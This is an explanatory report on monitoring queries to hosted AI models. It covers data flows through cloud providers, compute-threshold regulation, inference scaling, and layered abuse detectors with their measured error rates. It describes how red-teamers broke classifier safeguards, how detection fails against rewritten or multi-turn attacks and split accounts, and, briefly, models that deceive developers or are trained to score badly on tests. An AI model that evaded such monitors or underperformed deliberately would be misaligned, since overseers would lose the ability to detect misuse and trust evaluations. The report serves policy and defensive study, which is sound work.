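# Monitoring queries to hosted AI models as a tool of governance, and its limits

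## What happens to a query sent to a hosted AI model, and who can see it?

Query monitoring is the recording and screening of what people send to AI models that run on a company's servers, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The user's device sends a request over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs and returns an answer. Every request passes through machines that a company controls, so that company can read, refuse, store or report it. Companies monitor queries mainly to enforce their terms of use. Governments are interested because monitoring might also show who is using AI and for what.

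Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer. Some AI rules take effect when a training run passes a set amount of computation, but queries arise only at inference. A query here means one request to a model, including the prompt, any attached files and the output returned. Models process text as tokens, which are often common words or fragments of longer ones. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and companies usually charge by the token.

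A hosted model stays on the servers of a provider or a cloud platform, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can then use and modify the model without the original developer's oversight. The two categories overlap, since a cloud company can host an open-weight model. Monitoring depends on who operates the machine that runs the model.

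### Content and metadata

The data in a query consists of content, which is the prompt, files and output, and metadata, which is everything around them, such as the account, payment details, location, time and number of tokens. Companies draw a similar line when they report on government requests. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, counts prompts and responses as content, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as non-content data. From metadata alone, an observer might learn that an account sent a very long document at two in the morning, but not what was in it.

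Some data doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide for customers who buy Claude through Microsoft, groups safety classifier scores with identifiers, usage and billing records as operational data that contains no prompts or completions. A classifier is an automated system that scores text or accounts for signs of prohibited use. Its scores don't contain the user's text, but anyone who sees a high score from a classifier for weapons questions can infer a good deal about what the user wrote.

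### One query from start to finish

A small firm might sell an app that summarises contracts. It has no model of its own, so it sends its customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that sells access to other companies' models. A property manager opens the app, uploads a lease and asks which clauses let the tenant leave early.

The firm can see everything in the app, including the customer's name, the lease and the question. Apps commonly add text before sending a query, such as standing instructions to the model or passages from a database, so the query that leaves is longer than what the user typed. It travels under the firm's account, so AWS may not know who the property manager is. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that apps built on its own service attach a "safety identifier" to each request. The app produces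 it by hashing the username or email address, which scrambles it into the same result each time without showing the original. OpenAI can then tell users apart without learning their names.

Bedrock next checks the firm's account. AWS asks for a valid payment method, and first-time customers for Anthropic's models also describe their intended use and give a website. The check is light, since AWS grants access as soon as the form is submitted, and customers who use one of Bedrock's connection points skip the form. To use Fable 5.2, the firm must also change a setting to let AWS keep and review its text, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If it has not, Bedrock returns an error instead of an answer. At this stage AWS is working with metadata, and Anthropic is not involved.

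Input screening happens before the model answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes only one instant block, for images that appear to contain child sexual abuse material. AWS may reject such a request and review the image. Microsoft screens more broadly on the models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's. Its filters evaluate prompts and outputs in real time for several types of harmful content. Any such filter has to process the text, and most privacy commitments in this field depend on the distinction between that and an employee reading it.

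The lease now reaches the model. AWS runs each maker's models in a dedicated account that the maker cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, so Anthropic does not see the lease even though it built Fable 5.2. At this point Anthropic controls only what it trained into the model beforehand, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will tend to refuse them on anyone's servers.

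The model itself does not store the exchange. Microsoft calls its hosted models stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or completions. A chat app must therefore either resend the earlier conversation with each new message or use a feature that saves the history on the platform. If the app resends the conversation, a single query late in a long chat can contain the entire chat.

The answer may pass through another filter before it reaches the user. According to Bengio and colleagues, an operator can also monitor the hardware, the model's internal computations, and the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer. In the example, only AWS can monitor these, because it runs the machines.

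AWS then keeps Fable 5.2's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them. For the slightly older Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS says that automated systems go through all the stored traffic and that its staff may look at what a classifier has flagged. These rules apply only to particular models. If the firm had chosen Claude Opus 4.8, AWS would have kept nothing, whatever the firm's settings.

After AWS deletes its copy, the firm can keep its own for as long as it likes. A court can order a provider to stop deleting data, as one did with OpenAI in 2025 during a copyright suit by the *New York Times*. That order did not cover OpenAI's customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs.

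### Other routes to a model

So Anthropic never receives the text of the lease. It may receive usage figures, because AWS reserves the right to give a model's maker information that excludes customers' content. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, AWS made customers agree to share their text with Anthropic. Now AWS does the human review itself, as a condition Anthropic sets for access, and passes no text on. The contracts allow this to change again. A 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* says that hosting on Bedrock gives the company no access to inputs or outputs, but makes an exception for "Covered Models", whose queries Anthropic may retain and review for safety.

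The same firm could reach a model in other ways, and each would put the lease in front of different companies.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who processes the text | What the other company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock | AWS | The firm and AWS | Anthropic: at most, usage data without content |
| Claude Fable 5.2 through Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | The firm and Anthropic | Microsoft: metered usage and billing |
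| An OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts in Foundry | Microsoft | The firm and Microsoft | OpenAI: no prompts or outputs |
| An open-weight model on rented chips | The firm | The firm | The landlord: account, payment, machine use |

Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of models, supplies two of these routes. A customer could buy Claude and an OpenAI model there and pay for both through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but a different company would handle the text in each case. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference for Claude and acts as the data processor. For some Claude models, the customer can choose to have inference run on Azure's machines. Anthropic then stores retained text there too, including anything its safety systems flag for its own staff to review. So neither the company that bills the customer nor the server's location determines who reads the text.

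A company that rents out only computing power sees the least. Its customers install whatever they want on the chips, so it normally handles no prompts, though it knows who is paying and how much computing they use. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a policy analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that non-confidential data, most of which these companies already hold, can show whether a job is large-scale training or inference and how much computation it has used.

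Measuring a chip's power draw gives similar information without access to its software. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran seventeen open-weight language models and twenty-five other programs. The method used only power draw to distinguish between training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models.

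Identifying training from a whole building's power use is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tried three decision rules on five non-training loads with a similar rhythm, and all five scored as training. One was ordinary inference, with requests arriving in regular pulses about once a second. A landlord or inspector with a power meter could therefore accuse a compliant site. Even a perfect reading would reveal only the type of work, so it could show that a chip was answering queries but not what they contained.

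### What a government can get

In the United States, authorities have to request records from the provider, and the legal process they need depends on whether they want content or metadata. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gives US agencies non-content data, and a warrant or its equivalent before it gives them content. It makes an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. It also tells users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids that or the circumstances are exceptional. Microsoft likewise requires a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content.

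The legal basis is fairly firm, though courts have not yet settled how it applies to AI. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and responses are both "contents" of electronic communications under the Stored Communications Act, the US statute on data that service companies hold. She notes that for more than twenty years courts have treated traffic between a person's browser and a company's server as a communication, even when no human is at the other end.

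Requests are few but rising. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those 75 content cases. Anthropic received far fewer requests in that half-year, with 20 for non-content data and two for content. Agencies mostly ask for metadata, which is easier to obtain and often enough to identify someone.

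An investigator who wanted the property manager's lease could not get it from Anthropic, which does not have it. AWS might have it for a month, stored under the firm's account. The obvious place to ask is the firm, and Anthropic urges agencies to send their requests directly to the business customer where they can. A rule requiring model makers to monitor queries would miss all of this firm's traffic unless it also covered AWS.

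Providers can also disclose data without receiving a request. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material and received 794 government requests of all kinds.

### Blocking, acting later and counting

An automated filter can block a query while it is being processed. The filter runs before the user sees the answer, so it must work quickly, usually with little information beyond the conversation. It therefore suits requests that are clearly objectionable from their text alone. Filtering does not have to leave a record. Microsoft, for example, says that its automated review does not store prompts or completions.

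Much misuse becomes apparent only when a system connects many queries that look innocuous individually. A company responds to such misuse after the fact by acting on the account, which requires some record of earlier queries and a way to tie them to one user. Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for recurring patterns and, if it finds signs of one, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models do most of the reviewing. Microsoft employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they retrieve it one request at a time with a manager's approval.

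The penalties are often blunt, because the company imposing them may not know who the user is. AWS writes to the email address on the account and may suspend a customer that does not reply. In the example, that would cut off the contract-summary firm and everyone who uses its app. Safety identifiers let OpenAI be more precise. It can block a single identifier for suspicious biology or chemistry activity, though it relies on the app's builder to stop that person from opening a new account. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI warns that it may temporarily cut off an entire organisation if that organisation has not given each user an identifier.

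Monitoring can also just produce statistics. Bengio and colleagues note that logs and incident reports yield data on how often AI incidents happen and what they are like, which can inform other decisions about risk. This blocks nobody, and the published figures need not name anyone. Simple totals, such as tokens per country or accounts per model, can come from metadata alone, and even a company that only rents out the hardware could supply some of them. Counting how many people asked about nerve agents requires a person or a program to examine the text.

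## Why watch queries when rules already cover training?

Governments that regulate the most powerful AI models mostly rely on a training-compute threshold, which applies legal requirements to a model if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. OpenAI used roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The argument for also monitoring queries is that much of a model's risk depends on how people use it, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

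### The thresholds and what they leave out

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The count covers all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data (Pistillo et al., *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*). A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to these models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

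President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but three states now use the same threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
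| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

California's law was the model for the other two. It requires developers above the compute threshold to publish a report when they release a new model, according to the text AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's law has the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and so does Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

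Some of these duties continue after release. A California developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. But the definition is narrow, covering mainly deaths, injuries, very large losses and models that deceive their developers, and a developer can report only what it has noticed. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory plans, and found that none attached an obligation to inference. So a regulator could read every required filing without learning who uses a model, for what, how intensively or with which tools. A homework app and an automated search for flaws in banking software could run on the same model, with the same training compute.

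### More computing per answer

How intensively people use a model matters because of inference scaling, which means using more computing on each answer to get a better one. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Software can ask it the same question fifty times and keep the best answer, or have it explore several approaches and drop the weak ones. These methods don't change the model's weights, so they don't count toward the computing used in training. OpenAI popularized inference scaling in 2024 with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Inference scaling helps most when a person or program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

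The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing this with pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The 0.7 figure is near the middle of the range from the underlying studies, which suggest that using ten times more inference compute is often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training compute.

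Suppose a provider trains a model of 100 billion parameters with 4×10²⁴ FLOP, which is 40% of the EU threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2×10¹⁴ FLOP. The provider then lets the model reason for longer, and the typical answer grows to 100,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the user never sees. Each query now uses a hundred times as much computing, an increase of two orders of magnitude. Under Ord's rule, this is equivalent to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude more training, so the model would perform like one trained with about 25 times as much computing, or 10²⁶ FLOP. This is ten times the EU threshold and equal to the American ones. The lower and higher conversion rates would give 4×10²⁵ and 4×10²⁶ FLOP. However, the training count is still 4×10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody has retrained the model.

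If average output rose from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per query, the provider would see the change immediately in its logs, because it bills by the token. A service that answers ten million queries a day would go from producing 10 billion tokens a day to a trillion, and every twenty days it would use as much computing as the model's entire training. A hundredfold increase in customers could raise the daily total by the same amount, so an outsider would need figures per query to tell which had happened. Neither the daily total nor the figures per query would show whether customers were proving theorems or breaking into computers.

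The conversion is approximate and does not hold at every scale. Ord notes that many techniques plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more inference compute might waste most of it. That limit has been rising, though. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

One real model close to the one in the example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model cited in Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its training took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, so a model well below the EU threshold could compete with one of the leading models of its time. It is weaker evidence about inference, because o1 also reasoned at length and efficient training may account for much of the result. A better test keeps the model's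 weights fixed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family performed on par with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini after repeatedly combining its own draft answers.

### Where companies spend the extra computing

Ord's conclusions depend on whether companies use the additional inference mainly to answer customers or to train new models.

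If most of the additional inference goes to customers, training thresholds lose much of their value. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference might perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Open-weight models would matter less, in Ord's view, because anyone who downloaded one would have to pay for all that inference. So would anyone who stole a company's weights. With the same chips, a developer using 100 times more inference per task could serve only 1% as many tasks at once. Query monitoring looks strongest in this scenario, since the most capable uses would need large numbers of chips, and many users would have to rent them or go through a provider that meters their use.

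Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, argue that inference scaling narrows the gap between the best closed models and open ones, so malicious users may turn to models that no provider is watching. I think the two positions are compatible because the effect of higher costs depends on how many tasks someone needs to run. Running a popular service at a hundred times the usual cost would be ruinous, but someone with a single hard problem, such as finding one exploitable flaw, might gladly pay that much. Whether malicious users turn to open models also depends on how far those models trail closed ones.

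If companies instead use inference during training, the effects are mixed. Slow, compute-heavy reasoning might produce better data for training the next model, in which case training compute would keep growing and thresholds would work much as before. The EU's count of training compute explicitly includes generating such data, while California's definition lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but does not mention artificial data.

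The other possibility is a loop in which a company gives a model extra computing so that it performs better, trains a new model to match those results without the extra computing, and repeats. The training step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. Its network suggested moves, a search program used those suggestions to look many moves ahead, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Even without search, the final network played at about the level of a human professional.

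Ord does not claim that the loop will work for language models, where it might stall early or take years of engineering. If it did work, a company could improve its best models quickly without releasing them. Customer queries would reveal none of this, because the company's own staff and software would be querying the models. Ord argues that the EU threshold brings oversight only once a company deploys the model, though Ansari cites a later legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use. California's summaries of internal risks provide some of the disclosure that Ord recommends.

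Ord wrote in early 2025, after reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, but training compute has grown since then. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote, no known model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above that level and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The training thresholds therefore still matter, although inference scaling has weakened them.

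### Gains from outside the model

Inference is one of several ways to make a finished model more capable. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that come from neither pre-training nor the standard training that follows it. They define the idea only in words and ask other researchers to develop a way to measure it.

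They distinguish three kinds of gain. Inference gain comes from using more computing power per task. Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or software that coordinates several copies. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the model found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware.

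All three make it harder for a developer to discover before release what others will be able to do with its model. Building a system around a model costs far less than training one, and once someone has found a method, it can spread freely. Training rules rarely apply to whoever builds the system. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Adding tools uses no training compute, so it doesn't trigger those duties.

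Query monitoring would reveal some of these gains better than others. Token counts would show inference gain. Systems gain would be partly visible. A customer's tools usually run on the customer's own machines, but their results return to the model as text in the next query, and the provider would have to examine that text to work out what the system was doing. Asset gain would be the hardest to detect, since a government agency is unlikely to send classified weapons data through an ordinary commercial service.

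Goemans and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that the underlying model still limits what tools or extra inference can achieve, and that the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require a frontier model. This is a good reason to add to training rules, but they also concede that the rules still cover the most capable models. The second objection is that the alternatives are premature or unworkable. They acknowledge that monitoring in the cloud faces serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles, but argue that waiting for the current approach to fail would leave governments unprepared. That argument supports research and preparation more strongly than an immediate mandate.

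*The Inference Gap* divides the problem differently, into three gaps in governance. "Threshold decoupling" occurs when a model below the threshold performs like one above it, as in the worked example. "Evaluation staleness" arises when testers give a model a fixed amount of computing and customers later give it more. According to the poster, small models with extended reasoning can beat models fourteen times their size running at standard settings. "Reasoning opacity" means that auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning, and that what they can see may not reflect what determined the answer. Agents, which call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, make all three gaps worse, because a test of one call can miss what hundreds of calls achieve together.

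Caparelli Piochi's proposed remedies weaken the case for watching users. Providers would declare the most reasoning a customer can buy per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that level, and keep full reasoning records for high-risk applications. Only the last remedy involves recording queries. In the worked example, a regulator could require the provider to test the model at 100,000 tokens per answer before selling that option. Monitoring would still be useful for systems that customers invent later, and for learning how customers use them.

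### Training rules and query monitoring compared

Pistillo and colleagues give the fullest defence of training thresholds. Training compute tends to rise with capability, and developers of the most advanced models cannot easily cut it without losing performance. Developers can estimate it before they start, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Pistillo and colleagues regard the threshold as a filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny, and they accept that it is an imprecise guide to risk. Specialised biology models, for instance, can be dangerous with far less training compute, which is why the 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for them.

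Token logs meet only some of these standards. They are numerical, and an auditor could check them against bills. But nobody can know before release how heavily people will use a model, and heavy use is a poor sign of danger because the largest accounts may belong to mathematicians or software companies.

Training rules also have the advantage of applying earlier. A developer that has to assess a model before release can delay it or add safeguards. Query monitoring starts only once customers have access, so the first serious misuse may succeed before anyone reacts. The difference is greatest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

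Training rules and query monitoring burden very different groups. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says New York's law applies in practice to a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A unit the size of the Commission's could plausibly examine each of their major models. Query monitoring processes the requests of everyone who uses a service, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. Ansari points out that it therefore affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring a training run.

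Critics argue that thresholds regulate the wrong thing or will not last. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, saying it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether the systems were used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 53, enacted a year later, still used the 10²⁶ figure. In September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to base national requirements on capability. Pistillo and colleagues had already argued against that approach because capability tests give different results depending on who runs them, developers can train a model to score well or badly on them, and a company may not know whether the law applies until it has paid for the model. They would use a compute threshold to select models, then test the capabilities of those models.

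Dean Ball's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that companies' economic incentives undermine these thresholds. A bank generally wants to grow, so a rule for large banks will keep applying to successful ones, but AI companies want to use less computing for the same result because it costs money. Ball concludes that governments must either keep raising the threshold, so that it applies only to the largest companies, or leave it unchanged and eventually regulate much of the industry. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6×10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU threshold.

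Legislators can change what triggers the rules. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, though it would be more complicated and harder to apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of proposals for international AI agreements, lists one that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a separate limit of 10²³ for later training. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's law, lists which companies to cover among the choices California must make early on.

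Token counts have the same weakness as training counts, because developers also want to reduce the computing needed for each answer. Techniques such as distillation and storing the weights at lower precision already do so. If a regulator set an alarm at 100,000 tokens per query, a later model might do the same dangerous work in 10,000 and never trigger it, while ordinary coding agents triggered it constantly. Goemans and colleagues doubt that even today's misuse would involve enough extra computing for a cloud company to notice.

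They see more promise in combining signals. If a classifier flagged possibly dangerous content from an account whose computing use had just jumped, the company could inspect the relevant records, unless it had verified the customer and the activity fitted a legitimate purpose. Gains in model efficiency would weaken this approach less, because it would not depend on the amount of computing alone. But the company would have to scan what people write and find out who they are, which would intrude on privacy much more than counting tokens.

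## How do providers detect abuse among millions of queries?

The largest providers already look at both the text of queries and information about the account. They work in stages because examining every query closely would cost too much. A cheap automated check scores all the traffic, and a slower, more accurate one examines the small share that looks suspicious. The provider then reviews the accounts behind the most concerning queries, sometimes with human reviewers. Much of this design reflects the fact that seriously malicious users are so rare that even an accurate check flags far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

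### From the first check to a ban

The first check has to run on every query, so providers keep the computation it needs as low as they can. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all turned to probes, which are very small classifiers that score a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Because the model already computes these numbers, a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model would need about 8 billion.

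In a system built by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, a probe scores each answer as the model writes it. One odd word can raise the score, so the system averages over neighbouring tokens and reacts only if the score stays high. It then passes the exchange to a language model that Anthropic trained to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system refuses the query if a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% language model) is too high. Anthropic can let the probe flag many harmless queries because a flag leads only to this second check.

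OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Fast classifiers first pick out anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, whether or not it is dangerous. A slower model called a safety reasoner then compares the answer with OpenAI's written list of threats, and the system blocks answers in the high-risk categories. For higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing harmful.

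A user whose request is flagged may still get an answer. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This reduces the help available to someone trying to build a weapon, though a student with an innocent question also gets a somewhat worse answer.

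Providers can also act against the account. At OpenAI, an account that passes a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. The reviewers include specialists in biological threats, according to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's July 2025 safety report on an agent that could browse the web and use other software. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, suspend it, or ban it. In egregious cases it may notify the police, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

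One of these penalties, more severe than a single refusal but less severe than a ban, is a stricter refusal policy. OpenAI trained Astra to follow this second policy and can switch it on for accounts the company considers risky. Astra could therefore answer a question for one user and refuse the same question from another.

In 2025 OpenAI tested its account reviews on two days of traffic from people it had asked to attack ChatGPT agent. Every tester active on those days was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. But the testers were attacking the system as hard as they could, so the result is weak evidence that the same process would catch a careful attacker.

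### Misuse spread over many queries

An account's history can reveal misuse that no single query would. Someone might ask how a hospital's booking software handles logins, then how to scan a network, then for a script that copies large numbers of files. The hospital's own IT department could have good reasons for all three requests, but they are more suspicious together, especially if other queries suggest that the person doesn't work there.

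One cyber risk OpenAI considered for Astra is that people may combine permissible steps into a harmful whole across several conversations, accounts, products and tools. For biological weapons, it expects that a dangerous user would need repeated, tailored help, over weeks or months according to the 2025 report on ChatGPT agent. That gives a provider many chances to notice, so OpenAI worries less about one bad answer getting through than about someone who can keep coming back.

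The provider first has to know which queries come from the same source. OpenAI looks for people who return after a ban or operate several accounts, but it withholds details of its safeguards that might help attackers. Shared payment details and internet addresses are obvious clues, but a whole university may share one address, so linking accounts can cast suspicion on unrelated users.

Some requests are hard to link to one another. OpenAI separately monitors Astra for actions that users did not ask for, and some requests reach that system without anything identifying their conversation. The system can still check each of these requests, but it can't join them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

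### What the laboratories have measured

Recall is the share of abusive cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag raises both, so a figure for one means little without the other. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are abusive, and it also depends on how common abuse is.

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real queries. Cunningham and colleagues tested that design and its successors by offering rewards for defeating them. Testers looked for a single strategy that would work on eight questions about weapons. A design was considered to have seriously failed if one strategy drew out answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

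Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the newest version, a probe followed by a language model, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to discover. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the new system is probably more robust, but the comparison is based on only 14 failures. Bengio and colleagues note that determined users can sometimes get past even several layers of safeguards.

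The new system needs about 3.5% as much extra computing as the older one. If the older one still added 23%, the new one would add less than 1%. Anthropic also ran the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Per million queries, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The drop from 0.38% overstates the new design's improvement, because a later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%.

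The 0.05% figure is a flag rate, and Anthropic did not report how many of those flags were correct. Even if every one was wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%. Recall, the share of abuse that a detector catches, is unknown on real traffic because nobody can count the abuse it misses. Laboratories estimate recall from known attacks instead. Roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's best probe, used alone, on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier testing.

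OpenAI published recall and precision for both stages of its 2025 biology monitor. The first stage, which only had to recognise biology, had 96% recall and 74% precision on a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The second stage, which separated dangerous help from other biology, had 84% recall and 65% precision on a deliberately hard test that included borderline cases and attacks an earlier version had missed. Biologists labelled every example in this second test by hand.

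Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%, but the test sets differ too much for this to be a fair estimate of the whole system's recall. The precision figures are even less useful for predicting performance in practice. If half of the cases in the hard test were dangerous, the second stage must have wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. It would presumably make fewer such errors on ordinary biology homework, but dangerous requests would also be far rarer, which lowers precision.

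SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra as a complete system by sending it a mixture of harmless requests and ones that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

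Google's figures are the most detailed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared probes with the much more expensive method of giving a language model the whole text and asking for a verdict. The table shows the probe they chose for further study alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models.

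| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests: wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions: wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns: wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests: caught | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns: caught | 74% | 86% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection: caught | 58% | 79% |

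Both methods were far more likely to flag a harmless question about security than an ordinary coding request. They also caught fewer attacks when the intent emerged gradually, even within a single conversation. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones produced fewer errors than using Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide.

These results depend heavily on the test set. One alternative probe wrongly flagged about 1% of short coding requests, but 82% of harmless prompts of nearly a million tokens. A provider that tested the probe only on short prompts would have discovered the problem after launch, once it started blocking programmers who uploaded large amounts of code.

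### One malicious account in a hundred thousand

Suppose a provider has 10 million active accounts a day, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. Its first check flags 95% of the malicious accounts (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, is 95 out of about 10,095, or just under 1%.

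Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common malicious accounts were to begin with. The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The odds that an account is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000. The first check multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950, raising them to about 1 to 105. A second check with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% multiplies them by another 90. About 86 malicious accounts and 100 harmless ones remain, so precision rises to 46%.

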